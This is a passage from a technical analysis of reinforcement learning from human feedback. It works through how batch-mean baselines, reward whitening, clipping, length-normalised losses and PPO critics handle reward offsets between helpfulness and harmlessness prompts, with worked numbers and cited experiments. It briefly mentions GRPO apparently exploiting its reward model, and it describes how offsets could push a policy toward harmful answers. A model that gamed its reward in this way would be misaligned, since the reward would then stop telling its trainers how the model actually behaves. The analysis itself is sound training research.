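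These results probably understate the effect category offsets could have in RLHF. Success rates can differ by at most 1, the gap between a right and a wrong answer, but the gap between two categories in a learned reward model has no such limit. In the example batch, the gap between categories is about three times the gap between the better and the worse response.

### Why symmetric rewards might help

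Hu and colleagues say REINFORCE++ works best with symmetric rewards, such as −1 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. They say a variant that first subtracts each prompt's group mean also handles rewards of 0 and 1. They offer this as practical advice and report no separate experiment to test it.

The residual offset explains why symmetric rewards would help an algorithm with a zero baseline. Take a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time. With rewards of 0 and 1, the residual offset is 0.9, which is 90% of the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. With rewards of −1 and 1, the offset is 0.8 and the gap is 2, so the offset is only 40% of the gap. Symmetric rewards also give wrong answers a negative advantage, so they partly substitute for a baseline.

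That explanation doesn't apply to REINFORCE++ as its formulas define it. Doubling rewards of 0 and 1 and then subtracting 1 gives rewards of −1 and 1. Subtracting the batch mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the doubling, so the advantages are the same under either scheme. The differences between easy and hard prompts remain in both. If symmetric rewards do help, there must be another cause, perhaps the KL penalty. REINFORCE++ subtracts this penalty from the reward before normalising, so doubling the reward gap between right and wrong answers halves the penalty's relative weight.

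### Results with learned reward models

For general RLHF, Hu and colleagues compared REINFORCE++ with three algorithms whose baselines come from the same prompt and so remove a prompt-level offset. One of the three, ReMax, generates a second response by always taking the most likely next token and uses that response's reward as the baseline. They started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on 20,000 varied prompts, using a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. The scores are from Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests.

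| Algorithm | Responses per prompt | Baseline | Score | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | Batch mean | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | Group mean | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | Mean of the other three | 44.6 | 866 |
| ReMax | 1 + 1 | Most-likely-token response | 45.1 | 805 |

The only method here that leaves noise from residual offsets in the advantage came within 0.1 points of the top score. This is decent evidence that a large batch and varied prompts can make the noise tolerable in ordinary RLHF, at least for overall answer quality.

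This result is little evidence about rare categories of prompts. The paper gives one score per algorithm, with no breakdown by category, and doesn't report how much the reward model's averages differ between categories. If harmlessness prompts were a small part of the 20,000, they would have had most of the offset noise, and a benchmark of chat requests would hardly show the resulting harm.

The methods differ in their KL penalties as well as their baselines. REINFORCE++ puts the penalty in the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term with a different estimator. This could explain some of GRPO's faster drift from the reference model, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign that GRPO was exploiting the reward model. Although GRPO and RLOO both remove the offset, their scores differ by 2.2 points, slightly more than the largest gap between REINFORCE++ and another method,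 and the table has no error bars.

Prompt diversity may have helped the single-response method, REINFORCE++. Choi and colleagues give the gradient's variance as Σ_w/B + mΣ_b/B, where Σ_w is the variation within prompts, Σ_b is the variation between them, and m is the number of responses per prompt. Reducing m from four to one lowers the variance by 3Σ_b/B, while a residual offset increases only Σ_w. If all the methods drew equally large batches, REINFORCE++ would have had the less noisy gradient whenever the offset added less than 3Σ_b to Σ_w, even before counting the noise in a baseline computed from a few responses.

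Hu and colleagues also prefer a batch-wide baseline because, they argue, a group baseline teaches the policy to beat its other answers to the same prompt rather than to be good globally. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, similarly warns that using a separate baseline for each prompt can lead to overfitting on simpler prompts and to reward hacking. But neither kind of baseline changes the expected gradient if it is independent of the sampled response, so switching between them cannot by itself give the policy a more global goal. Any such benefit would have to come from a change in gradient noise, from removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, or from a greater variety of prompts.

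Ahmadian and colleagues compared a running-mean baseline with RLOO on the mixed prompts of HH-RLHF. They measured each method's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, as judged by GPT-4. With the Pythia model, the running-mean baseline won 37.9% of comparisons, while RLOO won 47.6% with two responses per prompt and 43.7% with four. With a Llama model, the running-mean baseline won 55.3%, while RLOO won 62.2% with two responses and 64.1% with four.

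RLOO drew two or four times as many responses per prompt, which could explain its lead even if offsets had no effect. TL;DR Summarize allows a rough check because it has only one kind of task, summarising posts. On it, Ahmadian and colleagues report win rates of 70.7% for the running mean and 74.2% and 77.9% for RLOO with two and four responses, again with Pythia. If category offsets were the running mean's main handicap, RLOO's lead should be clearly larger on HH-RLHF. It is larger there with two responses (9.7 points against 3.5) but smaller with four (5.8 against 7.2). The two datasets' win rates are also measured against different reference answers, so the comparison gives no clear sign of a category effect.

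A small experiment by Gong and colleagues comes closer to comparing the baselines directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 2,048 HH-RLHF prompts, with a reward model fitted to 5,000 preference pairs. Their method, BASIS, also samples one response per prompt during training, but it gives each prompt its own baseline, a weighted average of the other rewards in the batch. The weights are based on 32 responses per prompt that the starting policy produced in advance. Gong and colleagues standardised all rewards with one fixed mean and standard deviation, which preserves differences between categories. Later in training, BASIS reached higher rewards than both REINFORCE and REINFORCE++.

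This is the expected direction if the batch mean leaves residual offsets that hurt training. But a baseline for each prompt also removes real differences in difficulty between prompts, and the experiment reports only the average training reward, with helpful and harmless prompts pooled. Isolating the effect of an offset would require shifting one category's rewards by a known amount while keeping everything else the same, which none of the three experiments did.

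## Global reward whitening and the claim that high-scoring categories dominate

Global reward whitening subtracts the mean of all rewards in a batch, as the batch-mean baseline does, and then divides by their standard deviation s:

r̃ᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s, with s² = (1/N) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)².

Whitened rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Developers often whiten rewards because the scale of a reward model is arbitrary. For example, a reply in the forum thread *Reward Model reward value range* recommends whitening rewards before PPO for this reason. Whitening removes a constant shared by all rewards, but not offsets that differ between prompts.

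### Where whitening sits in the pipeline

A training program can rescale rewards or advantages at several points, and the names are easy to confuse. *ppo norm* (2023), a technical blog post, uses "reward normalization" for rescaling the reward model's score for a whole response before the program adds the KL penalty. It uses "reward whitening" for rescaling the per-token rewards after that step, when each token's reward includes a KL penalty and the last token's reward also includes the score. Advantage whitening comes later, after the program subtracts the baseline.

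Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, which documents PPO in the TRL training library, lists reward whitening as an option that is off by default. In TRL version 0.8.3, whose code *ppo norm* quotes, this option divided by the standard deviation and then added the mean back. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* describes an option, also off by default, that normalizes advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the batch. Up to version 0.21 this option was called `normalize_reward`, although it always acted on advantages.

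In verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, the PPO and REINFORCE++ code whitens advantages across the batch, but the standard RLOO and GRPO code does not. The whitening function subtracts the mean by default, according to ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.utils module*, which adapts verl's code. REINFORCE++ has no critic, so without a KL penalty or a discount, whitening its advantages is the same as whitening the rewards.

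Adding the mean back matters if the algorithm has no other baseline. The rewards in the example batch would become −2.02, −2.60, −3.85 and −4.56, all negative, so every sampled response would become less likely. The rest of this section assumes that whitening subtracts the mean and, except where it discusses tokens, that each response counts once.

### The category gap inflates the standard deviation

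The variance of a batch is the sum of the variance within categories and the variance between them. If a share p of the responses is helpful and the mean helpful reward is higher by Δ, then

s² = (average variance within a category) + p(1 − p)Δ².

In the example batch, the two parts are 0.24 and 2.05, so s is 1.51. Without the category offset, s would be 0.49.

| Prompt | Response | Reward | Whitened | Whitened after removing the offset |
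|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Better | −1.39 | +1.23 | +0.89 |
| Helpful | Worse | −2.26 | +0.66 | −0.89 |
| Harmless | Better | −4.15 | −0.59 | +1.10 |
| Harmless | Worse | −5.23 | −1.30 | −1.10 |

Whitening reduces the residual offset but does not remove it. The offset goes from +1.43 to +0.95 for the helpfulness prompt and from −1.43 to −0.95 for the harmlessness prompt. The differences between responses to the same prompt also shrink. After whitening, the harmless gap is 0.71 and the helpful gap is 0.57, but they would be 2.20 and 1.77 if the batch had no offset. Both are about three times smaller because the gap between categories increases the standard deviation by which whitening divides the rewards.

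A larger offset makes this worse. If the gap between categories were ten times as large, the whitened residual offsets would be close to +1 and −1, and the harmless gap would be only 0.08. Whitening limits the total size of the advantages, but a larger offset takes up a larger share of that total.

The factor of three is probably too high for real responses, because the four scores are averages and individual scores vary more. The reward model's accuracy allows a rough correction. If score gaps within pairs are normally distributed, an average helpful gap of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.38% imply a standard deviation of about 1.3. The same calculation for the harmless pairs gives about 1.7. The average variance within a prompt is then about 0.84, the category gap accounts for about 70% of the total variance, and the signal shrinks by a factor of about 1.9. This estimate omits differences between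 prompts of the same kind, which would also enlarge the denominator.

### What a smaller signal changes

Dividing every advantage by the same number leaves the gradient's noise relative to its mean unchanged. On the harmlessness prompt, the average change in θ falls from 0.27 to 0.18 and its standard deviation from 0.72 to 0.47, so the ratio stays the same. The optimizer may also undo most of the change in scale. AdamW, the default in Hugging Face's RLOO program, divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor in all gradients nearly cancels.

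The factor does matter when the program rescales the reward model's scores but not the KL penalty. *ppo norm* shows that rescaling the scores before adding the penalty is equivalent to changing the penalty's coefficient, β. Dividing the scores by s has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying β by s. A category offset that raises s from 0.49 to 1.51 therefore makes the KL penalty about three times as strong relative to the reward.

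Suppose β is 0.5 and the reference model gives the two harmless responses equal probability. The optimal policy gives the better response 99% of the time with s fixed at 0.49, but only 81% of the time with s fixed at 1.51. For the helpfulness prompt, the same change in s lowers the probability of the better response from 97% to 76%. An offset has no effect on the optimal policy when the algorithm uses raw rewards, but with whitening it can change that policy through the denominator, s. In both categories the policy moves towards the reference model, so neither category gains at the other's expense.

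If the program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before whitening, as REINFORCE++ does, whitening shrinks the reward gap and the penalty by the same factor. If the penalty is a separate term in the loss, whitening shrinks only the reward term, and the developer would have to lower the penalty coefficient β to keep the same balance.

### Subtracting the group mean first

When a program samples several responses to each prompt, it can subtract their mean reward before computing the batch's standard deviation, so that the category gap doesn't affect it. Hu and colleagues do this in a variant of REINFORCE++ for reasoning tasks. In the example batch, this method gives +0.89 and −0.89 for the helpful responses and +1.10 and −1.10 for the harmless ones, with or without the offset.

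Another version subtracts the group mean but still divides by the standard deviation of the original rewards. This removes the residual offset but keeps the inflated denominator, so the advantages are ±0.29 and ±0.36. It is not invariant, because adding an offset to one category changes the size of every update. Swift, a training library that implements the method of Hu and colleagues, has a setting for choosing between the two denominators.

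In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of scaling rewards on mathematics problems, using models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and batches of 128 problems with eight responses each. After subtracting the group mean, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch gave better accuracy than dividing by each group's own. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* cites this result for its option to scale GRPO's advantages by the batch's standard deviation. Hu and colleagues report a similar improvement on mathematics problems that the model solves with Python tools. Their variant reached an average accuracy of 24.10%, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 21.85% for PPO.

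Liu and colleagues also tested subtracting the batch mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Training was more stable this way on easy problems, where the policy's answers soon earned nearly identical rewards and dividing by the very small standard deviation made updates excessively large. On hard problems, where rewards stayed spread out, removing the division made little difference.

A category offset would prevent this kind of instability, but only by shrinking the whitened signal. The gap between categories keeps s large even after the policy has learned to produce responses with nearly equal rewards within each prompt. If the spread within both prompts in the example batch halved, s would fall only from 1.51 to 1.45, so the whitened signal would nearly halve too. Without an offset, s would also halve, and the signal would stay the same size.

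Neither group of researchers added a known offset to one category of prompts, and mathematics rewards have no category gap like the one in HH-RLHF. Their results support using a batch-wide standard deviation rather than a group one, but they do not measure how much including a category gap in the batch-wide figure would harm training.

### Which category has the most weight per sample

The claim that high-scoring categories dominate could mean that each sampled response from such a category changes the policy more. A response's weight in the update depends on the size of its whitened advantage, which depends on how far its reward is from the batch mean in either direction. A low-scoring category can therefore have as much weight as a high-scoring one. The following figures use the example's four scores with different shares of harmless prompts.

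| Harmless share | Standard deviation s | Mean size of advantage, helpful | Mean size of advantage, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.01 | 2.55 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.45 | 2.66 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 5.44 |

When the two categories are equally common in a batch, neither dominates. Otherwise, the rarer category has more weight per sample, because the batch mean is closer to the common category's rewards. In a batch with 10% harmless prompts, a harmless response has about six times the weight of a helpful one, even though it scores lower. The high-scoring category therefore dominates per sample only when it is the rarer one.

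This weight is mostly noise. At a 10% share, the residual offset makes up nearly all of the 2.66, while the better and worse harmless responses differ by only 1.12.

### Which category receives positive advantages

Dominance could also mean that training reinforces high-scoring categories and suppresses low-scoring ones. Every sample in the example batch fits this pattern. The bell-curve estimate above suggests that most individual responses would too, again if prompts in the same category have similar average scores. With equal shares of each category, about 97% of helpful responses would have a positive advantage and about 92% of harmless responses would have a negative one.

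Dividing by s cannot change a sign, so whitening produces the same signs as subtracting the batch mean alone. These signs affect how readily the policy commits to its early answers, but not the expected gradient.

### Which category has the larger expected gradient

Dominance would change what the policy learns on average only if one category's expected gradient grew relative to the other's. Whitening with a fixed mean and standard deviation cannot cause this, because it divides both gradients by the same standard deviation, s. In the example batch, the expected change in θ falls from 0.22 to 0.14 on the helpfulness prompt and from 0.27 to 0.18 on the harmlessness prompt. Harmlessness, the lower-scoring category, has the larger expected update before and after whitening because its two responses are further apart in reward.

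In practice, the program computes s from the same responses that it weights, so each response affects the s that divides its own reward. An extreme case is a batch with one helpful response and one harmless response. Whitening always turns the higher reward into +1 and the lower into −1, so the helpful response gets +1 and the harmless response gets −1, whether each is the better or the worse response to its prompt. The expected gradient is therefore zero on both prompts, and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. With 1,024 responses split equally between the two categories, the same effect reduces the expected gradient by only about 0.2%.

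Global whitening can shrink the gap between better and worse responses more in a rare category than in a common one. In a batch with 63 helpful responses and one harmless response, s is 0.52 and the harmless response's advantage is −4.41 if it is the better one. If it is the worse one, its more extreme reward raises s to 0.60, and its advantage is −5.55. The harmless gap is therefore 1.14 and the helpful gap about 1.56, although the harmless gap was larger before whitening. In a batch of 1,024 with the same share of harmless responses, the effect of a harmless response's reward on its own whitening reduces the harmless gap by only about 4%.

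The bias works against any category that is rare and far from the mean, even a high-scoring one. This bias is a reason to compute the statistics over the whole batch rather than separately over the few responses on each processor.

The mix of categories also changes from one batch to the next. If 1% of prompts are harmless and a batch has 64 responses, just over half of batches contain no harmless response. In those batches s is about 0.44, and the gap between the two helpful responses is 2.0. One harmless response in the batch reduces that gap to about 1.56, even though the helpful responses are unchanged. Hugging Face warns that without dividing by the standard deviation, the size of an update depends on the reward scale and the composition of the batch. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation removes the dependence on a common scale, but the size of an update still depends on the composition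 of the batch when categories have different offsets.

### Clipping rewards can erase one category's signal

Reward clipping replaces every reward outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Developers may use it to limit the influence of extreme scores. It differs from PPO's clipping, which applies to probability ratios. Hugging Face's RLOO program supports reward clipping but doesn't apply it by default.

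Suppose a developer sets a floor of −4 on the raw scores in the example batch. The helpful scores stay at −1.39 and −2.26, but both harmless scores become −4. The expected gradient from the reward is now zero on the harmlessness prompt and unchanged on the helpfulness prompt. If the developer first adds 2.865 to the harmless scores to remove the offset, both are above the floor and the policy learns from them as before.

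Here the offset does change the expected gradient, because after clipping its effect depends on the response. The floor raises the better harmless score by 0.15 and the worse one by 1.23, so both become −4 and no baseline can restore the difference. RLOO and GRPO, which compare responses to the same prompt, would give both an advantage of zero. A batch-mean baseline would give both the same negative advantage, which contributes only noise.

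Whitening after clipping strengthens the effect. The floor reduces s from 1.51 to 1.13, so the gap between responses to helpfulness prompts rises from 0.57 to 0.77, while the gap between responses to harmlessness prompts disappears. Only the KL penalty then constrains the policy on harmlessness prompts. If training on helpfulness prompts makes the model more willing to comply with requests, the reward no longer discourages it from complying with harmful ones. Ouyang and colleagues' prediction that the model would neglect harmlessness becomes plausible under these conditions.

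Clipping can erase the reward differences within a category, and which category is affected depends on the limit and on whether raw or whitened rewards are clipped. A floor on raw scores removes information from low-scoring prompts, and a ceiling removes it from high-scoring ones. Clipping whitened rewards affects the category that is far from the batch mean. With limits of −2 and +2 and a 10% share of harmless prompts, the harmless rewards of −2.11 and −3.22 both become −2. With a 90% share, the helpful rewards of +2.98 and +2.12 both become +2, so the high-scoring category loses its signal.

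### Statistics over tokens

The verl code for REINFORCE++ computes the mean and standard deviation over response tokens, so when all tokens of a response carry the same reward, a 300-token response counts three times as much as a 100-token one. This moves the batch mean towards the average reward of the category with longer answers.

If both helpful answers in the example batch have 300 tokens and both harmless answers are 100-token refusals, the mean rises from −3.26 to −2.54 and s falls to 1.32. The helpful advantages become +0.87 and +0.21, and the harmless ones −1.22 and −2.03. Half the responses are harmless, but their residual offset is as large as if they made up a quarter of a batch of equally long answers. In a large batch this offset is still noise, because the mean and standard deviation barely depend on any single response.

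Whitening token rewards before computing advantages turns each token's reward r into wr + b, where w and b are constants for the batch. *ppo norm* argues that a critic can learn to absorb this change because it can roughly predict how many more tokens the policy will write. But the total added by b depends on the response's actual length. If b is positive, the policy can raise its reward by writing more, even when the critic predicts the average length perfectly.

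This bonus can be large. Suppose every response in the example batch has 100 tokens and the KL penalty is zero, so the final token's reward is the score and the other 99 rewards are zero. The TRL code from version 0.8.3 would give w = 2.80 and b = +0.058. Without a discount, about 52 extra tokens would then add as much reward as the difference between the better and worse harmless responses. Even an offset shared by all prompts matters here, because b and the length bonus would be zero if the reward model's scores averaged zero.

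### Averaging the loss over each response

Length can also turn a residual offset into a bias through the policy's loss. Liu and colleagues compare two ways to combine the losses of individual tokens. Token-level aggregation adds up the losses of all tokens in the batch and divides by their number. Sequence-level aggregation first averages over the tokens of each response, which divides a response's gradient by its length |y|. A residual offset d then adds

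E[(d/|y|) ∇log π(y|x)] = d ∇E[1/|y|]

to the expected gradient. This is generally not zero when responses to the same prompt differ in length. A positive residual offset favours shorter answers, and a negative one favours longer answers.

The effect can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose the better response to a harmlessness prompt is a 50-token refusal and the worse one is a 200-token harmful answer. With a batch-mean baseline of −3.26, their advantages are −0.89 and −1.97. Dividing by length gives −0.018 for the refusal and −0.010 for the harmful answer. Sampling the refusal then lowers its probability more than sampling the harmful answer lowers that answer's probability, so on average the policy moves towards the harmful answer. Whitening divides both numbers by the same s, so it cannot change the direction. With the prompt's expected reward as the baseline, the policy would move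 towards the refusal.

Hu and colleagues' objective for REINFORCE++ includes this division by length, while verl uses token-level aggregation by default. In mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues found that token-level aggregation worked better for pretrained models, while sequence-level aggregation worked better in most runs with already aligned models. RLHF usually starts from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations, so a developer might well choose sequence-level aggregation based on this result. With a batch-wide baseline and a large reward gap between categories, that choice would teach the policy to write shorter answers in the high-scoring category and longer ones in the low-scoring category, regardless of quality.

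## PPO with a learned critic

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and this prediction is the baseline. Because the critic takes the prompt as input, it can learn that harmlessness prompts score lower than helpfulness prompts and include the difference in the baseline. Until it has learned this from the rewards in training, part of the offset stays in the advantage.

In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that a critic predicted higher values for prompts with higher average rewards. They froze a 35-billion-parameter policy and its critic, then compared the critic's value before the first token with the average reward of separate responses to the same prompt. They also examined wrong answers longer than 20,000 tokens, which all received a reward of −1. The average advantage of these answers was close to zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones, whereas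 a batch-mean baseline would have given them all the same advantage.

The rewards in that test came from a program that checks answers, so the prompts differed in difficulty, not in reward offset. In both cases, the critic only has to predict a different average reward for each prompt.

### The value loss

Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the critic's loss contains the reward itself, so an offset does not cancel:

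L(V) = E[(V(s_t) − R)²].

Here s_t is the prompt and the tokens before token t, and R is the reward of the finished response. The critic minimizes its loss by predicting the average reward over all the ways the policy might continue from s_t. Adding δ(x) to the rewards raises this average by δ(x) at every token, so a perfectly trained critic leaves no offset.

PPO's critic must learn each prompt's reward level as well as the relative quality of the responses to it. Wu and colleagues count this as a disadvantage, and it is also why PPO is not invariant to prompt-level reward offsets.

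Updates to the critic also affect the policy one step late. *T1* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks in a Linux terminal. Its training program updates the critic before the policy in each step, but computes the advantages from the values the critic gave before that update. This keeps a response's own reward out of its baseline.

### From one global mean to two category means

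If the critic has learned only the global mean of the example batch, −3.26, it leaves the same residual offsets as a batch-mean baseline, +1.43 on the helpfulness prompt and −1.43 on the harmlessness prompt. Once it has learned a fraction f of the gap between the categories, the residual offsets are (1 − f) · (±1.43). The table shows the two responses whose advantages have the wrong sign at the start, with each response treated as a single action.

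| Share of gap learned, f | Residual offset | Advantage, worse helpful response | Advantage, better harmless response | Standard deviation of change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±1.43 | +1.00 | −0.89 | 0.72 |
| 50% | ±0.72 | +0.28 | −0.18 | 0.36 |
| 75% | ±0.36 | −0.08 | +0.18 | 0.18 |
| 90% | ±0.14 | −0.29 | +0.40 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.44 | +0.54 | 0 |

All four advantages have the right sign once the critic has learned about 70% of the gap. The variance from the offset is proportional to (1 − f)², where f is the fraction of the gap learned, so about 9% of it remains at that point.

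Offsets that differ between prompts of the same kind are harder to learn than a category offset, because the critic must tell those prompts apart. *SPPO* (2026) gives an idea of how much a critic can learn about individual prompts. Over 200 prompts, the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.642 with the policy's success rate in 64 attempts, so they account for about 41% of the variance in success rates (0.642² ≈ 0.41).

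Shen and colleagues compared their critic with REINFORCE++, which uses a batch-mean baseline, using one response per prompt. With the 35-billion-parameter model, the best checkpoint averaged 80.9 on seven benchmarks with the critic and 70.4 with REINFORCE++, which improved early and then declined. The baseline doesn't explain all of this difference, because their method also gives each token its own advantage and selects prompts of medium difficulty. The method also beat a variant of GRPO by 4.1 points when both sampled groups of responses, even though a group mean already provides a baseline for each prompt.

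### Which tokens receive the critic's error

Most PPO programs compute advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the changes in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. For a response of T tokens, GAE defines

u_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

A_t = u_t + γλu_{t+1} + (γλ)²u_{t+2} + … + (γλ)^(T−t) u_T.

The reward r_t is zero except at the last token, where it is R, and the value after the last token is zero. The discount γ is usually 1 for language models. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later changes in prediction receive. With γ = λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and A_t = R − V(s_t). With λ = 0, a token's advantage is only the change in prediction immediately after it.

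Now suppose the critic's predictions are too low by the same amount d at every token, and γ = 1. Before the last token, V(s_{t+1}) and V(s_t) are both too low by d, so the error cancels in u_t. At the last token there is no later prediction to cancel it, so u_T = R − V(s_T) contains the whole of d. GAE then passes this error back through the response, and a token n steps before the end receives

λⁿ d.

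With λ = 0.95, a token 10 steps before the end receives 60% of the error, and a token 100 steps before the end receives 0.6%. With λ = 0.99, the token 100 steps before the end receives 37%. With λ = 1, every token receives the full error.

A lower λ therefore reduces the total noise from an offset. If every token's score function has the same average squared length, the offset adds as much variance at λ = 0.95 as it would if only about ten tokens received it in full. For a 100-token response, that is about a tenth of the variance it adds at λ = 1.

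Lowering λ can shrink the reward signal along with the offset. If the critic predicts the same value v throughout a response with reward R, the advantage n steps before the end is λⁿ(R − v). The offset and the difference between better and worse responses both shrink by a factor of λⁿ, so the signal at each token is no larger relative to the offset. Early tokens can benefit from a low λ only if the critic's prediction changes as the response gets better or worse.

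The cancellation also requires γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, each token before the last adds (1 − γ)d = 0.01d to its own u_t. At λ = 0.95, these errors add up to about 17% of d on tokens far from the end.

Some programs adjust λ to the response length T. Shen and colleagues use λ = 1 − 1/(αT) with α = 1.5, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with α = 0.4. In a long response, the first token then receives about exp(−1/α) of a constant error, which is 51% for α = 1.5 and 8% for α = 0.4.

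### A bias towards shorter or longer answers

With λ below 1, a constant critic error can also change the expected gradient because, as with a discount below 1, the share of the error that enters a token's advantage estimate depends on how many more tokens the policy writes.

Suppose the policy can end a helpful answer now or write 20 more tokens, each with probability one half. If the critic predicts only the global mean, the residual offset is +1.43. The token that ends the answer receives all of it, while the token that continues receives 1.43 · 0.95²⁰ = 0.51. If one parameter sets the log-odds of ending, the offset raises it by ¼ · (1.43 − 0.51) = 0.23 on average. This is about as large as the expected change of 0.22 from the reward difference on the helpfulness prompt. On a harmlessness prompt, the same calculation gives −0.23, which favours continuing.

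Until the critic learns the offset, GAE with λ < 1 favours shorter answers in the high-scoring category and longer ones in the low-scoring category. More generally, Qi and colleagues note that GAE's advantage estimate is biased for λ < 1 unless the critic is exact at every stage of a response.

Leaving out unfinished responses can cause another bias. Developers sometimes exclude responses that reach the length limit from the policy update, because their rewards describe incomplete answers. The score function then averages to zero only over all responses, not over those that remain in the update. Without GAE's weighting, a residual offset d contributes

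d ∇P(response finishes | x)

to the gradient, if the update counts the excluded responses as zeros. A positive residual offset rewards the policy for finishing in time, and a negative one rewards it for running over the limit.

The overall level of the critic's predictions matters even when the reward has no offset. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When unfinished responses were excluded from both the policy's and the critic's updates, their share approached 100%. The critic had learned the average reward of finished responses only, so the policy had no direct incentive to finish. Keeping unfinished responses in the critic's updates reduced their share and raised rewards, although reward still dropped sharply once.

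### What slows the critic down

A new critic is usually a pretrained language model with a newly initialised output layer, called the value head, and its first predictions are unrelated to the reward. If they are all zero, the residual offsets in the example batch are −1.83 and −4.69, the same as with no baseline. On the harmlessness prompt, the standard deviation of the change in θ is then 2.35, compared with 0.72 with a batch-mean baseline. Whitening the advantages removes only the part of this error that both categories share.

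Large errors can also slow learning when gradient clipping limits the size of each update. Shen and colleagues point out that for a value head V = w·h, the gradient is (V − R)h for the head's weights and (V − R)w for the hidden state h. A larger offset increases both gradients, so if the whole gradient is clipped to a fixed maximum norm, the offset takes more updates to learn. Because w starts small, the head's gradient is much larger than the rest, and clipping them together leaves the underlying language model with very small updates. Shen and colleagues therefore raised the critic's clipping limit from 1 to 10.

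Value clipping limits the critic in a different way. The program replaces the squared error with

max{(V − R)², (V_clip − R)²},

where V_clip is the new prediction restricted to within ε_v of the old one. Once a prediction has moved by ε_v towards the reward, the clipped term is the larger one. Its gradient is zero, so the critic stops learning from that token until the next batch. With ε_v = 0.2, a critic that starts from the global mean needs about eight batches to learn the category means in the example. A critic that starts from zero needs about 24 to reach −4.69. These counts assume that the program makes several updates per batch, because clipping has no effect on the first update, and that no single update overshoots the limit.

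Yang and colleagues use ε_v = 0.2 for rewards that average about 0.35, so the limit allows changes of more than half the average reward. With the example's reward model, the same limit is only a seventh of the residual offset. A developer who copies the setting from one kind of task to another could slow the critic's learning without noticing.

The critic's training targets can also slow its learning. Many programs train the critic to predict A_t + V(s_t), using the old critic's values and GAE with λ below 1. If the old predictions are too low by d, the target for a token n steps before the end corrects only λⁿd of the error. At λ = 0.95, the target 100 tokens before the end corrects 0.6% of the offset. The factor that reduces the effect of the critic's error on early tokens also slows the correction of that error there. The critic therefore learns the offset near the end of the response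 first, and the correction spreads backwards over later batches.

Using the final reward R as the critic's target at every token avoids this delay. Qi and colleagues tested this change by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, keeping λ = 0.99 for the policy. Training became more stable and reached high rewards sooner. The rewards were only 0 or 1, so the experiment supports using final rewards as targets but does not measure how fast a critic learns a category gap.

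The critic takes longer to learn rare categories because they contribute little to its average loss. Suppose a critic has a separate output for each category and minimizes half the mean squared error by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. It halves its error after about 14 updates for a category with half of the prompts, 69 updates for one with 10%, and 693 for one with 1%. Optimizers such as Adam reduce this difference. But the rare category also starts further from the global mean, so the critic has more to learn about it from fewer examples.

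Noisy prompts can slow things further. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a linear value head, the average squared gradient on a prompt is proportional to

(V − E[R])² + Var(R).

In the example, the squared residual offset starts at 2.05, while the reward variance is 0.19 for the helpfulness prompt and 0.29 for the harmlessness prompt. The offset therefore dominates the critic's early updates. As the critic learns the offset, reward variance becomes the larger term, and prompts with more varied rewards have more influence on each update.

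To measure this, Zhou and colleagues collected 512 responses at each of three points in training. Prompts with more variable rewards tended to produce larger critic gradients, especially later in training. Their method divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. This would give more weight to harmlessness prompts if the policy refuses most harmful requests in similar words, because the rewards for those prompts would vary little. But the method estimates the standard deviation from 16 or 32 responses per prompt, and the mean reward of those responses could serve as a baseline without a critic.

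The policy also changes during training, so the critic must keep adjusting its predictions. This probably matters less for offsets than for the rest of the reward, because the reward model, and therefore δ(x), stays fixed. If the policy learned to give only the better response to the harmlessness prompt, its expected reward would rise by 0.54, about a fifth of the category gap. To keep up with such changes, Shen and colleagues gave the critic five times the policy's learning rate and trained it twice on each batch.

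### Starting the critic closer to the answer

Early RLHF implementations, including the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model. The copy already contains the prompt features that produce the offset. At the end of a response, it initially outputs the reward, excluding any KL penalty. Its outputs for unfinished responses are less reliable because reward models are normally trained to score only complete ones. Even so, it would probably start with more of the reward gap between prompt categories than a new value head does.

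Another approach is critic warm-up, which means training the critic before updating the policy. Warm-up suits offsets well because an offset learned from the starting policy remains correct when the policy changes. But the warm-up data must cover every category, and its rewards must come from the same reward model used in later training.

Responses from other policies can serve the same purpose. Shen and colleagues pretrained their critic on responses from policies of different strengths, because the starting policy produced too few long, correct answers. Those policies have different average rewards on the same prompt, so a critic trained on their responses will be somewhat wrong about the current policy's average reward. But a prompt-level offset is the same for every policy, so the critic can still learn it from these responses.

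Evidence on how much warm-up helps is mixed. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it in their small test, but that test ran for 1,500 steps of 1,024 responses, or about 1,050 responses per problem, so even a critic that started badly had plenty of time to learn. They warmed up every critic for 15 steps in their larger runs, so those runs don't show how much warm-up helps.

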